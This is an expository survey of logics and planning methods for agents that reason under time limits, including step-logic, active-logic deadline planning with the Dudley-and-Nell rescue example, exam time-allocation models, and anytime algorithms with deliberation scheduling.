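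The agent can come to believe a longer sentence before a simpler one. In the version that Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis describe, the agent gets each axiom at the first step whose number is greater than both the axiom's number of connectives and the highest index on its letters. The axiom P₀ → (P₀ → P₀) has two connectives, so the agent has it at step 3. The simpler sentence P₀ → P₀ is not an axiom, and the usual textbook proof of it needs an axiom with eight connectives, which the agent gets at step 9. The proof then takes two applications of modus ponens, so by this route the agent believes P₀ → P₀ only at step 11.

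The observer can prove what the agent believes at a given step, but whether the agent will ever believe a sentence can be harder to find out. For an agent that reasons only with propositional logic, a test for tautologies would answer this. For an agent that also reasons with statements about every *x*, the question is undecidable. Drapkin and Perlis are mostly interested in what an agent can know within some finite time, "whether that be 10 seconds, or 10 years".

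Since the SL0 agent is deterministic, anyone could find out what it believes at step 50 by running it for 50 steps. The theorem shows that the observer's axioms are enough to derive this without running the agent. Drapkin and Perlis took this as a guarantee that they had fully specified an agent. They had not yet formalized the wise men, who have to reason about one another and about time, which the SL0 agent cannot do.

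### Beliefs that arrive later

Most epistemic logics model an agent's beliefs with possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The agent believes whatever is true in every world it considers possible. This makes the agent logically omniscient, because whatever follows from its beliefs is also true in all those worlds.

Alechina and Logan (2001), in *Logical Omniscience and the Cost of Deliberation*, propose two logics that include deliberation time but keep more or less standard possible worlds. Their agent reasons perfectly but needs time to do so. If it believes *p* and *p* → *q* now, it believes *q* after a delay, like the exam student who knows how to integrate but has not yet finished the integral. The agent may use any decidable logic, meaning one in which some procedure can always settle whether a sentence follows from others.

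Jamroga and Tabatabaei, in *Accumulative Knowledge Under Bounded Resources*, point out that this approach does not treat time as a quantity that the agent can have more or less of. An observer can use the approach to describe what the student does not yet know but will work out, but not to compare what she would know given ten minutes with what she would know given twenty.

Ho Ngoc Duc's logic makes a weaker claim about the agent. Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, argues that most attempts to avoid logical omniscience go too far in the other direction and make the agent "logically ignorant". They take away some of its powers of inference for good, although real people can often work out a consequence if they think for longer. Duc's main axiom is

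K*A* ∧ K(*A* → *B*) → ⟨F⟩K*B*.

Here K*A* means that the agent knows *A* now, and ⟨F⟩ means "after some course of thought", where a course of thought is any finite sequence of one or more inferences. The axiom means that an agent who knows *A* and *A* → *B* can come to know *B* by thinking. Duc proves more generally that if *B* follows from *A* in propositional logic, and neither sentence mentions knowledge, then an agent who knows *A* can come to know *B*. But the agent need not know even the most obvious consequences yet. For example, it is not a theorem that an agent who knows "*A* and *B*" knows *A*.

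Duc also has to assume that the agent remembers its premises. Suppose a student knows "*A*, and if *A* then *B*" and wants to conclude "*A* and *B*". She separates the two parts, uses modus ponens to get *B*, and then joins *B* to *A*. If she has forgotten *A* by then, she cannot take the last step. Duc adds an axiom that the agent still knows what it knew before, however it reasons, but restricts the axiom to sentences that thinking cannot make false. This excludes "I do not know *B*", for example, which becomes false if the student works out *B*. To avoid similar trouble, Duc excludes sentences with words like "now" and "later" from what the agent can know.

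Duc considered naming each inference in the formula, so that an observer could follow the student's three inferences one by one. The final logic replaces all these names with ⟨F⟩, partly because an observer often cares only about the result, and partly because logicians can divide the same reasoning into basic inferences in many ways. The observer therefore can't tell from the formula how many inferences the agent needed.

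W1 could not use this logic to solve his puzzle. Even if he knows that W2 can work out his own colour after some course of thought, W1 can infer nothing from W2's silence, because W2 may still be thinking or may not have tried. W1 needs to know that W2 would have finished by now. In step-logic he can assume this, because the agent draws every available inference at every step.

*Why explicit knowledge is not enough*, a section of Duc's thesis, acknowledges two related gaps in the logic. It cannot express that an agent can solve a problem within a certain time, and it has no formula for "agent 1 knows that agent 2 will know α after some reasoning", because ⟨F⟩ cannot appear inside a K. The thesis proposes to describe agents with statements of the form "if asked about α, the agent can reliably derive the answer within *n* time units". "Reliably" excludes luck. A shooter may hit a target a kilometre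 away once but be unable to repeat it, and an agent with several procedures may happen to pick the fastest. If W1 knew that W2 could reliably find his own colour within *n* steps and was trying to, W1 could learn something from W2's silence after that.

The thesis suggests estimating *n* from the complexity of the sentence and the agent's computing speed. Such estimates often describe the worst case, so they could be much longer than the time the agent needs. A cautious W1 who relied on one would avoid mistakes but might wait so long that W2 spoke first.

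### Inferences with a price

In other logics, each inference uses up resources. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents* (2024) mentions several in its survey of related work. They belong to dynamic epistemic logic, in which events such as public announcements change the set of worlds an agent considers possible. In these logics, the agent's own inferences can change that set too.

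These logics can include impossible worlds, which break the laws of logic. A student who believes *p* and *p* → *q* may still consider a world in which both are true and *q* is false, because she has not yet noticed that *q* follows. To apply modus ponens, she must have the premises and enough capacity left for the inference. Applying it updates the worlds she considers so that she believes *q*, and reduces her capacity by the amount the inference requires.

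If the student has ten units of capacity and each application of modus ponens uses two, she can finish a proof that needs five applications but not one that needs six. With twelve units she could finish both. The designer can also assign more units to harder kinds of inference, such as going through several cases. An observer can therefore ask how much further the student would get with more capacity, a comparison that delayed belief did not provide.

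However, a budget does not by itself represent the passage of time. Its units might stand for memory or attention, and even when they stand for minutes, subtracting two of them from the student's capacity does not change the time in her world. A logic could describe how her budget runs out without describing how a train gets closer while she thinks. To describe both, the designer has to connect each subtraction from the budget to the passage of time and to changes in the world.

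In other recent logics, gathering evidence uses up resources but inference does not. Majer and colleagues attach to each piece of evidence the budgets that would be enough to obtain it. This lets them separate what an agent could observe in principle from what it can observe within its budget. Jamroga and Tabatabaei give the example of a medical program that must find out whether a patient's disease is serious. It can run one test that takes five hours and two that take two hours each. With five hours available, it is guaranteed to find out, whichever useful test it starts with. They distinguish this guarantee from the weaker claim that some sequence of tests would settle the matter, since the program may not know which sequence to choose. But the program draws all its conclusions as soon as the results come in, so its reasoning takes no time.

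### Why awareness is different from delay

A logician using Fagin and Halpern's awareness logic can describe the student before she finishes her integral by leaving the answer out of the set of sentences she is aware of. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis object that it is unclear why the answer should be missing from that set. She has read the question and is still working out the answer.

A logician could give the student one awareness set for 9:00 and a larger one for 9:12, but only by already knowing what she will have worked out by each time, which is what the logic was supposed to describe. Jamroga and Tabatabaei similarly criticize approaches that simply list what an agent knows, because these approaches need a new model for each new amount of resource.

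Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that SL0 partly resembles awareness logic, since its agent cannot use axioms it has not yet received. But in SL0 a fixed rule determines when each axiom arrives, so the observer can work out how the agent's beliefs will grow.

*Depth-bounded epistemic logic* (2023) limits how deeply an agent can nest thoughts about knowledge, such as "she knows that he knows that I know". It applies this limit to the muddy-children puzzle, a relative of the wise-men puzzle in which children work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. It gives upper and lower bounds on the depth the children need to solve the puzzle, and a child with too little depth will not solve it by thinking longer.

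Limits on awareness or depth make the wise men's problem harder because W1 cannot tell from W2's silence whether W2 is slow or has never thought of some necessary step. In the first case W1 can wait for him, but in the second W2 may stay silent forever.

### When the agent itself has no clock

W1 reasons about the puzzle while also observing W2, and he can solve it only because he keeps track of the time. Most of the agents in this section do not keep track of time. Alechina, Logan and colleagues write in *Reasoning about other agents' beliefs under bounded resources* that much of the work on bounded reasoners uses logic to describe them from the outside. They study agents that reason about one another's beliefs, and find that these agents can get those beliefs wrong.

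Alechina and Logan (2010), in *Belief ascription under bounded resources*, show that if agents have limited computing power and memory, nothing guarantees that they will ever be right about one another's beliefs, however long they reason. They propose that each agent model how the other reasons, for instance which formulas it prefers to work on. An agent who knows the other's strategy will get the other's beliefs right in the limit. This would help W1, but it does not ensure that he is right by step 9. A wise man who is unsure how fast his colleagues think has good reason to wait until the 29th minute if the king allows thirty.

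An agent also needs a clock to manage its own thinking. The SL0 agent has no sentences about steps, so it cannot tell whether it has been working on a proof for ten steps or ten thousand. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis say that ordinary logic works well for modelling an agent "from afar", but that an agent can reason about the passing of time only if its own language can refer to time.

Suppose an observer proves that Dudley will finish his plan to rescue Nell at step 400, and that the train will reach her at step 350. If Dudley has no beliefs about what step it is, this proof does not help him. He will keep looking for the best plan past step 350, even if all his inferences are correct.

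## Planning while the deadline approaches

To stop planning in time, Dudley has to compare the time left before the train arrives with the time his plan still needs. The clock rule of step-logic gives him the time left, and a planner that Nirkhe and colleagues built in active logic adds an estimate of the time needed. Each round of planning, comparing plans or estimating how long they will take takes a step, so Dudley's belief about the time moves forward as he works.

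Dudley estimates roughly how long his actions will take. He measures the time he spends deliberating about his plans as it passes, but does not forecast it. Nirkhe and colleagues suspect that in general nobody could.

### Partial plans, context sets and projections

A partial plan is a list of actions, each with the conditions it needs and the results it should have. Dudley builds his plan backwards from the goal of having Nell out of danger by step 50. He knows that pulling her off the tracks would achieve this, so he adds that action to the plan first. He can't pull her while she is tied, so he adds releasing her. He can release her only at the tracks, so he adds running there. Some of these actions are too general to carry out directly, so he breaks them into smaller ones. "Release Nell", for example, becomes three actions.

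For each plan, Dudley also keeps a context set, which contains the relevant facts he has observed, the actions in the plan, and whatever he has inferred would be true if he carried the plan out. A projection fills the gaps by assuming that things stay as they are until something changes them. When Dudley sees that Nell is tied up, he projects that she will stay tied up indefinitely. Once his plan includes releasing her, he projects that she will stay tied up only until he does so.

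Projections can be wrong, and correcting them takes time. In one of the paper's examples, Dudley sees a full bucket at step 0 and sees someone drop a ball into it at step 4. He projects that the bucket was still full, so he infers a spill and a wet floor. At step 5, a reliable observer tells him that the bucket was not full. Dudley labels each conclusion with the projections behind it, so he can find and drop the conclusions that depended on the bucket being full, but he does not stop projecting a wet floor until step 8.

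### The working estimate of time

Dudley's working estimate of time, or WET, adds up two quantities for every action A in the plan:

WET = Σ (PET(A) + EET(A)).

EET, the execution estimate, is how long the action itself will take. Dudley may have a stored belief about this, as someone might know that their dryer cycle takes 45 minutes. Otherwise, if he knows how the action's start and finish times are related, he subtracts the start time from the finish time. PET, the planning estimate, is how much time he still needs to plan the action. He counts one step if he has to break the action down, one if he has not fixed when it will happen, and one if some other detail is missing, such as where a run begins. He subtracts one step if fixing the time of an earlier action will also fix the time of this one.

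The plan stays alive as long as

Now + WET ≤ *d*,

where *d* is the deadline. If the sum is larger, Dudley freezes the plan, which means that he stops refining it but may come back to it later. He repeats the test at every step. Anderson, Josyula and colleagues, in *Time-Situated Agency*, explain why an agent has to keep checking in this way. They compare carrying out a long-term intention to a car journey, during which the driver keeps checking progress and making corrections. A thrown ball allows no such corrections.

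Some actions have no fixed length. Dudley can see from a distance that Nell is tied up, but not which knots hold her. He knows two common kinds that take two steps to undo, and if he doesn't recognise the knot, he will have to cut the ropes, which takes eight steps. He bases his estimate on the longest time, plans to bring a knife, and waits until he can see the knots to decide how to free her. Other actions, such as beating egg whites until they form stiff peaks, continue until something happens. If this usually takes three minutes, Dudley estimates three minutes, and if there are no peaks after six, he has reason to suspect that something has gone wrong.

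### The rescue, step by step

In the simplest version of the rescue, Nell is 30 paces away, each pace takes one step, and the train will reach her at step 50. Dudley knows all this at step 0. The table shows how his estimate of the steps remaining changes. Its last column adds the current step to that estimate to give the step at which he expects to finish.

| Step | Dudley's progress | WET | Now + WET |
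|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | has planned to pull Nell clear; adds releasing her | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | adds the run; splits the release into three actions | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | fills in that the run starts from home | 9 | 13 |
| 5 | splits the run into 30 paces | 38 | 43 |
| 6 | fixes the times of the paces | 37 | 43 |
| 7 | has taken the first pace | 36 | 43 |
| 35 | takes the last pace | 8 | 43 |
| 37 | begins to release Nell | 6 | 43 |
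| 41 | pulls her off the tracks | 2 | 43 |
| 42 | has nothing left to do | 1 | 43 |

Each estimate describes the plan as it stood one step earlier. The estimate at step 2 covers only the pull, which takes one step to schedule and one to carry out. The release then adds five steps, two for planning and three for execution. By step 4, Dudley has done part of that planning, so the release adds only four steps, but planning the run adds three. This brings the estimate to nine, which does not yet include any paces of the run.

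At step 5 he estimates that he needs 38 more steps: two to plan the run, 30 to run, four for the release and two for the pull. The estimate then falls by one with each step, so the predicted finish stays at step 43. He actually finishes at step 42, because his estimate is always one step behind his plan.

Of the 42 steps, 34 are physical actions: 30 paces, three for the release and one for the pull. Six of the other eight come before he starts running, and he uses the remaining two at the tracks to set the exact times of the release and the pull. Nell is safe with eight steps to spare.

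### Why the early estimates were too low

At step 4, Dudley's figures implied that he would finish at step 13. He could not have reached Nell by then, since she was 30 paces away, as he had known since step 0. But WET covers only actions that are already in the plan and whose durations he has worked out. The run was in the plan, but he had not yet worked out its duration, so in effect he counted it as zero.

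A plan can therefore pass the test because Dudley knows too little about it. Suppose Nell were 60 paces away. He could not reach her by step 50 even if he set off at once, but he would treat the plan as feasible until he saw the problem at step 5. He would lose little in this case because refining the plan is quick. But if he discovered the long action only at step 30, he might have no time left for any other plan.

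Nirkhe and colleagues write that the agent tries to estimate an upper limit on the time it needs. The eight steps for an unknown knot are such a limit, but the estimate is too low because it omits the duration of the run. They also mention counting the unknown estimates in each plan. A cautious agent could then prefer a plan with a longer but better-known duration.

A complete estimate can still be wrong. An action may take longer than estimated, the world may change and make the plan obsolete, or Dudley may do everything on time and still not get the result he expected.

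### Developing two plans and dropping one

Dudley could also save Nell by getting the driver to stop the train. His neighbour, five paces away, has a telephone. Dudley allows five steps to get through, since he may have to redial, and five more to explain the emergency. The driver then needs two steps to stop the train.

Dudley develops the two plans in turn, working on one for a fixed number of steps and then switching to the other. Nirkhe and colleagues call the plans that he is currently switching between the interleaving list. As long as there is time to carry them all out one after another, he keeps them all, because one may fail. At every step he adds up their estimates, and if

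Now + WET₁ + WET₂ > *d*,

he drops the plan with the larger WET from the list. The rescue on foot has a WET of 38 once he has counted the run. The call needs 15 steps from him and two from the driver. Together they come to 55, which is more than the 50 steps he had at the start. He drops the run to the tracks and sets off for his neighbour's house.

Under this rule, Dudley tends to keep the plan he has thought about less. His estimate for the rescue is nine before he counts the run and 38 afterwards. In a separate trace of the telephone plan, his estimate at step 3 is seven, because he has not yet counted the walk to the neighbour's house or the dialling. If he compared a detailed rescue plan with a vague telephone plan, the second would look shorter partly because it was vague. Nirkhe and colleagues acknowledge that the plan with the largest WET may be the most refined. They suggest a better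 rule might weigh planning time, execution time and decision time separately.

The rule also leaves out how likely each plan is to succeed. Running to Nell depends only on Dudley, but the call depends on a telephone connection and a cooperative driver, and the paper raises the possibility that the driver is a villain. Dudley keeps the rescue on foot in reserve in case the call fails, but he may not have time for it. The rescue alone left him only eight spare steps, and walking to the telephone and trying to get through would take ten. Unless the neighbour's house is on the way to the tracks, he would find out too late that the call had failed.

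Nirkhe and colleagues expect agents to differ in how long they keep several plans going. A cautious agent may keep developing two plans and risk missing the deadline, while a daring one commits to a single plan early. The basic rescue ran as a Prolog program, but they had not implemented stopping the train, which they describe as a speculative example. Nirkhe's summary of the dissertation on which the planner draws, *Time-Situated Reasoning Within Tight Deadlines and Realistic Space and Computation Bounds* (1994), also reports that several aspects of the design were implemented and tested.

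### A small memory and a limited amount of thinking per step

So far, Dudley has applied every rule to every belief at each step, as an SL7 agent does. To keep the number of inferences manageable, Nirkhe and colleagues divide his memory in two. Long-term memory holds everything he has come to believe. Short-term memory holds a fixed number of beliefs, *K*, and in general he can draw inferences only from these. He also always has access to the current time and a list of topics he is concentrating on.

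This list determines which beliefs he retrieves. While he works on the rescue, it contains the actions he still has to refine, so he retrieves what he knows about untying people and leaves facts about eye colour in long-term memory. New observations also join the list for a few steps, because they may matter. If he notices a telephone while planning to run, he may think of calling the driver. When more than *K* beliefs are relevant, the implementation chooses among them at random.

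A second limit applies to inference. Each rule has a drain factor, and the drain factors of the rules that Dudley applies in one step cannot add up to more than a fixed maximum. Suppose the maximum is ten, and the drain factor is six for refining a plan and one for modus ponens. Dudley could then refine one plan and apply modus ponens four times, and anything else would have to wait for the next step.

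Under these limits, an agent can fail to use relevant knowledge in time. In another of the paper's examples, Dudley's plan requires a certain high-rise building to be pink. He believes that all high-rises are pink but has not yet applied this to the building, so he plans to paint it. When he later infers that the building is already pink, he has to recognise that painting it is unnecessary and remove that step from the plan. An agent with unlimited memory can make the same mistake if it needs a long chain of inferences to reach the missing fact.

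Nirkhe and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with *K* at least two, there is a way of retrieving beliefs that lets an agent with a small memory eventually prove everything that an agent with unlimited memory can.

The proof first replaces every rule that needs more than two premises with a chain of rules that need at most two. For example, a rule with the premises A, B and C becomes one rule that combines A with B and another that combines the result with C. The agent then retrieves its beliefs two at a time and applies every rule that fits, never retrieving the same pair twice. Each conclusion is added to long-term memory, where it forms new pairs with the existing beliefs. If the agent numbers its beliefs and retrieves pairs in increasing order of the sum of their numbers, it will eventually retrieve every pair, including those needed for any given derivation.

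This works only if a belief is still usable when the agent retrieves it. The theorem therefore requires monotonic rules, whose conclusions the agent never has to withdraw when it learns more. It also assumes that new observations do not conflict with earlier facts and conclusions. The clock rule is not monotonic, because the agent has to give up Now(40) when it moves on to step 41. Suppose the exam student has a rule about starting part B at step 2400. If the rule is not in her short-term memory at that step, retrieving it at step 2700 does not help, because she no longer believes Now(2400). The theorem excludes all such reasoning, including the feasibility test, which compares a plan with the current time.

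The theorem also does not limit how long after step *i* step *j* can come. An agent with 100 beliefs has 4,950 pairs to go through, even without counting any conclusions it adds. At one pair per step, Dudley's 50 steps would cover all the pairs from ten beliefs (45) but not all those from eleven (55). With this method of retrieval, he might well not prove how to save Nell until long after the train had passed. To meet actual deadlines, Nirkhe and colleagues rely on the list of topics to bring useful beliefs together sooner, but they do not prove how much sooner.

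### An exam plan under the same test

The following trace uses invented numbers. The student has 60 minutes, each step lasts one minute, and her goal is to answer three questions in full. She knows from past papers that questions 1 and 2 take about 15 minutes each, but she cannot estimate question 3 until she has read it. She allows one minute for scheduling each question and another for breaking down a question she has not yet analysed.

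| Minute | The student's plan | WET | Now + WET | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | questions 1 and 2 | 32 | 34 | feasible |
| 3 | adds question 3, length unknown | 34 | 37 | feasible |
| 5 | finds that question 3 has four parts of eight minutes each | 65 | 70 | freezes the plan |
| 6 | questions 1 and 2, and two parts of question 3 | 49 | 55 | feasible |
| 7 | has scheduled everything and starts writing | 46 | 53 | feasible |
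| 22 | has finished question 1 on time | 31 | 53 | feasible |
| 40 | is still on question 2 and expects to need three more minutes | 19 | 59 | feasible |
| 43 | is still on question 2 and again expects to need three more | 19 | 62 | freezes the plan |
| 44 | two more minutes on question 2, then one part of question 3 | 10 | 54 | feasible |

At minute 3 her estimate is far too low for the same reason as Dudley's. The plan includes question 3, but she has counted only two minutes for planning it and none for writing it. Later, her estimate is wrong for a different reason. She knows she must keep working on a problem until she solves it, but not how long that will take, as with beating egg whites. Between minutes 40 and 43 she makes no progress on her estimate, and the plan runs past the deadline only because time has passed.

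The student goes beyond the rules in the 1997 paper when she gives up parts of question 3. Dudley chooses among plans for the same goal, rescuing Nell, which he can't partly achieve. The student has to replace her goal with a smaller one, because partial answers also earn marks. The test doesn't measure marks, so a plan to answer question 1 and then stop would pass it easily.

### The thinking that the estimate leaves out

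WET includes a few steps for preparing each action, but nothing for the time Dudley spends deciding between plans or adjusting them to protect his other goals. Nirkhe and colleagues leave this time out deliberately, to avoid a regress. If Dudley estimated how long he would spend thinking about his plans, he would also have to estimate how long the estimating would take, and so on. This time is counted only as it passes, when Now moves forward.

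In one example, Dudley plans to fetch the morning newspaper and notices that it is raining. While he works out how to stay dry, the clock keeps running, but his estimate of the time the plan will take still covers only the walk outside. Once he decides to wear a raincoat, finding it and putting it on become part of the plan, and his estimate increases.

This accurately tracks the time Dudley has spent, but it doesn't account for the thinking he has yet to do. Suppose that at step 10 he has a plan with a WET of 38, so he expects to finish at step 48. He must choose between two routes before he can begin, and choosing will take five steps. The plan passes the test at step 10 but fails at step 13, when the sum reaches 51. He could have saved Nell by taking either route at step 10.

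Nirkhe and colleagues admit that the estimates may be too low to be useful if planning keeps adding reasoning and no physical actions. They reply that people may not know how long a long stretch of pure thought will take either, and that the problem stays small as long as the agent eventually turns to physical actions. This argument fits Dudley, who spends 34 of his 42 steps on physical actions, but it fits the exam student less well because answering a question is largely reasoning of unknown length.

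The planner's accounting also depends on how much thinking fits into a time step. In the rescue, Dudley needs one step to take a pace and one step to refine his whole plan, however many actions it contains. Nirkhe and colleagues acknowledge that drawing all the available inferences at once requires unlimited parallel processing. Drain factors are meant to correct this, but for their small examples Nirkhe and colleagues assume that all the rules take about the same time. They also don't specify how long thinking steps take compared with physical ones. If each of Dudley's eight thinking steps took as long as three paces, he would finish at step 58, eight steps after the train.

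### Planning without expected utilities

Other researchers were already using expected utility to decide how an agent should use its thinking time. The agent estimates the value of a computation, which is the improvement that further thought would make to its choice, minus the loss caused by the delay. Nirkhe and colleagues object to relying on such calculations for three reasons.

They object first that these methods require too much knowledge in advance. The agent needs probabilities for events, utilities for outcomes, and information about how its own procedures perform with more or less time. A doctor making a familiar kind of decision may have much of this. Eric Horvitz and colleagues had applied such methods to high-stakes medical decisions, where earlier work had set out the options and their consequences. Dudley, on his first rescue, would have to work out the utilities himself while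 the train approaches.

This is a good reason not to assume that the numbers are available, but Dudley also relies on prior knowledge. He knows his running speed, how long it takes to cut ropes and how many steps to allow for a telephone call. Without these durations, WET would be of little use to him. He still needs less information than an agent that maximises expected utility. Nirkhe and colleagues say their planner can use reliable estimates where they exist.

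Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues also object that the other methods don't count all the thinking time. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, who coined the term "anytime algorithm" for procedures that can give an answer whenever someone interrupts them, treated the time needed to schedule deliberation as negligible. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues criticize Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald for the same reason, since they wrote that they had reduced the time spent on such reasoning to an "insignificant level". Leaving this time out does little harm if it really is tiny, but it matters more when the agent faces an unfamiliar problem and has to work hard to decide what to think about.

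The remaining objection is that being able to interrupt a procedure and get a rough answer is useful only when a rough answer is worth something to the agent. Dudley needs a plan that works by step 50, and Nirkhe and colleagues see little value in guaranteeing him an inferior solution before then. Their argument does not apply to the exam, where a half-finished answer can earn half the marks.

They conclude that the two approaches suit different problems, with utility-based methods better when the agent has more information. The drawback of their own approach is that they don't show any of it to be optimal. They did not aim to build an optimal planner, or even one as good as the best of its time, and they left experiments comparing heuristics for later. They therefore offer no evidence on how often their rules for retrieving beliefs or dropping plans would meet a deadline that other rules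 would miss.

Efficiency also remained a problem. Elgot-Drapkin and colleagues say that the biggest shortcoming of active logics is the production of too many unwanted theorems, and that they do not yet understand relevance and attention well enough to prevent it. *Active Logic and Practice* (Malec 2009) describes a Lund University group's attempt to use the logic for a service robot that has to replan its day when something goes wrong. The group's theorem prover could in principle do the necessary reasoning, but it was inefficient and possibly leaked memory. Malec changed the paper's title from "Active Logic in Practice" after realising how much work was still needed.

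Even if the feasibility test were fast and accurate, the exam student would still have to decide whether to keep planning. At minute 7 she expects to finish at minute 53. She can spend up to seven more minutes looking for a better plan and still satisfy the feasibility test, but the test gives her no way to judge whether a better plan would earn her more marks than seven minutes of checking her answers.

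## Dividing limited time between choosing and working

To compare more planning with more work, the exam student has to put a number on what planning does for the work that follows.

### Marks gained and minutes lost

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A student who starts on the first question she sees earns one mark a minute. If she first spends *s* minutes choosing what to work on, she earns

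*r*(*s*) = 1 + 0.5(1 − e^(−*s*/5))

marks a minute from then on. This rate climbs quickly at first and levels off just below 1.5. In an exam of *T* minutes she has *T* − *s* left for working, so her total is

*M*(*s*) = (*T* − *s*) · *r*(*s*).

| Length of exam (minutes) | Best time spent choosing (minutes) | Marks | Marks with no choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 21 | 20 |
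| 60 | 6.8 | 73 | 60 |
| 180 | 12.2 | 244 | 180 |

A little more choosing raises her rate by *r*′(*s*) for each of the *T* − *s* minutes that remain, but costs her the *r*(*s*) marks a minute she could have been earning. She should stop when the two are equal:

(*T* − *s*) · *r*′(*s*) = *r*(*s*).

Here *r*′(*s*) = 0.1e^(−*s*/5), and the condition becomes *T* = *s* + 15e^(*s*/5) − 5. The right-hand side is 10 when *s* is zero and grows with *s*, so a positive *s* satisfies the condition only if the exam is longer than ten minutes. The first minute of choosing loses her one mark and raises her rate by about 0.1 marks a minute, so she needs ten minutes of work to make up the loss. Later minutes of choosing raise her rate by less, so if the first moment of choosing isn't worthwhile, no later one is. For any rate that levels off like this one, the threshold exam length is *r*(0)/*r*′(0).

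In the sixty-minute exam, she doesn't have to get *s* exactly right. She earns 72.4 marks if she spends five minutes choosing and 71.6 if she spends ten. But if she spends twenty, she earns slightly fewer than the 60 marks she would have earned without choosing.

### Questions with lists of possible answers

Huynh and Majumdar's *How to take an exam if you must* models the work in more detail. Each question has a list of possible answers, exactly one of which is right, and the student starts with a probability for each answer. In every period she picks a question and checks one answer on its list. A failed check rules that answer out and makes the others more likely. She earns marks only for right answers that she finds within *T* periods. The model suits a mathematics exam, where a student with enough time could check whether a proof works, but not a question such as what Russia's currency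 is, because a student who doesn't know the answer can't work it out by thinking.

The agent always checks the most likely remaining answer to a question, so she only has to decide which question to try. If there are two questions, A and B, she can write her policy as a list such as AABAB. She follows the list until she answers one question, then spends the rest of her time on the other. Huynh and Majumdar prove that any two lists with the same number of As are worth the same, regardless of order.

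To see why, suppose she has five periods and allots three checks to A and two to B. The right answer is in place *i* on A's list and place *j* on B's. If *i* + *j* is at most five, she finds both answers. If it is more than five, she finds only A's answer if *i* is at most three, only B's if *j* is at most two, and otherwise neither. The order of the checks doesn't change any of these results.

The number of checks on each question matters, and the best number can be surprising. Suppose she has two periods, and questions A and B are worth one mark each. She is 99% sure of the first answer on A's list, and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over four others. B has two possible answers, each with a probability of 50%. With one period, she should try A. With two, she should start with B and, if the first check fails, try B's other answer.

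This policy is certain to answer B. Half the time she does so at the first check and has a period left for A, so she expects 1 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 1.495 marks. If she starts with A, she can expect at most 1.49. She would expect the same from trying B once and then turning to A whatever the result, because the order does not matter. The first policy does better only when the first check on B fails, because staying with B is then certain to earn a mark, while switching to A has a 99% chance of earning one.

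For two questions with equal marks, Huynh and Majumdar show that the student should divide her checks so as to make it least likely that they all fail. This can mean working through several unlikely answers to reach a promising one further down her list, so the best policy can change abruptly with the length of the exam. They construct beliefs for which she should start with question A and stick to it when the number of periods is odd, and do the same with question B when it is even, however long the exam is. They also consider a student who has no deadline, but for whom each period of delay multiplies the value of a mark by a constant factor below one. As that factor approaches one, her best policy cannot keep switching between A and B in this way.

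With three questions, the order can matter. In their five-period example, one of the best policies is to check C, B, C, B and B until a check succeeds. This policy is worth 0.92495 marks, while checking C twice and then B three times is worth 0.92298. The policies differ if the second check succeeds. Under the better policy, she has then answered B and does best to spend the remaining three periods on A, whose third answer is a good prospect. Under the other, she has answered C and does best to continue with B. With two questions, she never has to choose which question to check after a success, because only one is left.

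Every check in this model takes a period, but finding the policy takes no time. This omission may be harmless for two questions, since the student only has to compare *T* + 1 ways of dividing her checks. For *n* questions, Huynh and Majumdar bound the number of computing steps by a polynomial in *T* of degree *n* + 1. With ten questions, doubling the exam's length can multiply that bound by about 2,000. Even in the three-question example, a student who spent one period comparing the two orders would lose far more than the 0.002 marks at stake.

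### Procedures that can stop at any moment

A student who has to find her policy during the exam could use an anytime algorithm, which gives her an answer whenever she stops looking. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, also expect the algorithm's answers to improve the longer it runs, and want suspending and resuming it to add little overhead. As *Computational Limits* points out, a procedure can keep its answers from getting worse by storing the best one it has found so far.

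Dean and Boddy imagine a robot that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. A partition hides part of the belt, where someone puts down objects at irregular intervals. The robot can study each object between the partition and the end of the belt, and studying it longer makes a correct classification more likely. If the robot's procedure always takes ten seconds, it has no answer when only eight seconds are available and can't use the extra time when there are thirty. An anytime algorithm would help in both cases.

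A performance profile gives the expected quality of a procedure's answer for each amount of running time. In the invented exam, *r*(*s*) is a performance profile for the student's choosing. It has diminishing returns, meaning each extra minute adds less than the one before. Dean and Boddy also consider profiles that rise in a straight line, profiles that rise and then stay flat, and "one-shot" profiles, which stay at zero until the procedure finishes.

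Usually, the only way to get a profile is to run the procedure many times and record the results. Boddy and Dean (1989), in *Solving Time-Dependent Planning Problems*, do this for a simulated robot courier on a grid where each point has a 20% chance of being blocked. The courier must choose the order of its visits and a path between each address and the next. With a complete path, it travels on average 1.07 times the grid distance between two addresses. With no planned path, it works around obstacles as it meets them, which takes about three times as long as an unobstructed trip. The time saved grows in proportion to how much of the path it has planned. A separate procedure improves the order of visits by exchanging pairs of links in the tour, and comes within 2% of the shortest tour if it runs to the end.

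The courier can plan later paths while it travels along earlier ones, so much of its planning adds no time to the trip. The exam student cannot plan while answering, because both require the student's attention. When the order of visits is fixed, Boddy and Dean schedule the courier's planning by working backwards from the last path and giving each path as much planning time as is useful.

Combining the two profiles is harder because the value of planning a path depends on which addresses it connects, and the courier does not know this until it has chosen the order of visits. The profile for ordering visits predicts only the tour's total length, so Boddy and Dean assume that all the distances on the improved tour will be equal. They acknowledge that a longer tour can be quicker to complete than a shorter one.

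### Problems with different deadlines

An agent may also have several things to think about, each with its own deadline. Dean and Boddy call dividing its time among them deliberation scheduling. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an examiner collects part A of an exam after ten minutes and part B after twenty. Successive five-minute blocks would earn the student 8, 5 and 2 marks if spent on part A, and 9, 6, 4 and 1 if spent on part B.

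If she always takes the block that is worth most at the time, she starts with B for nine marks and then does A for eight. In the last ten minutes she can only work on B, for six marks and then four, which gives her a total of 27. Dean and Boddy's procedure fills in the timetable from the end. Since only B can earn marks in the last ten minutes, the procedure assigns both of those blocks to B, for nine marks and then six. A third block on B would add only four marks, so it assigns the first ten minutes to A, for eight marks and then five. This gives her 28.

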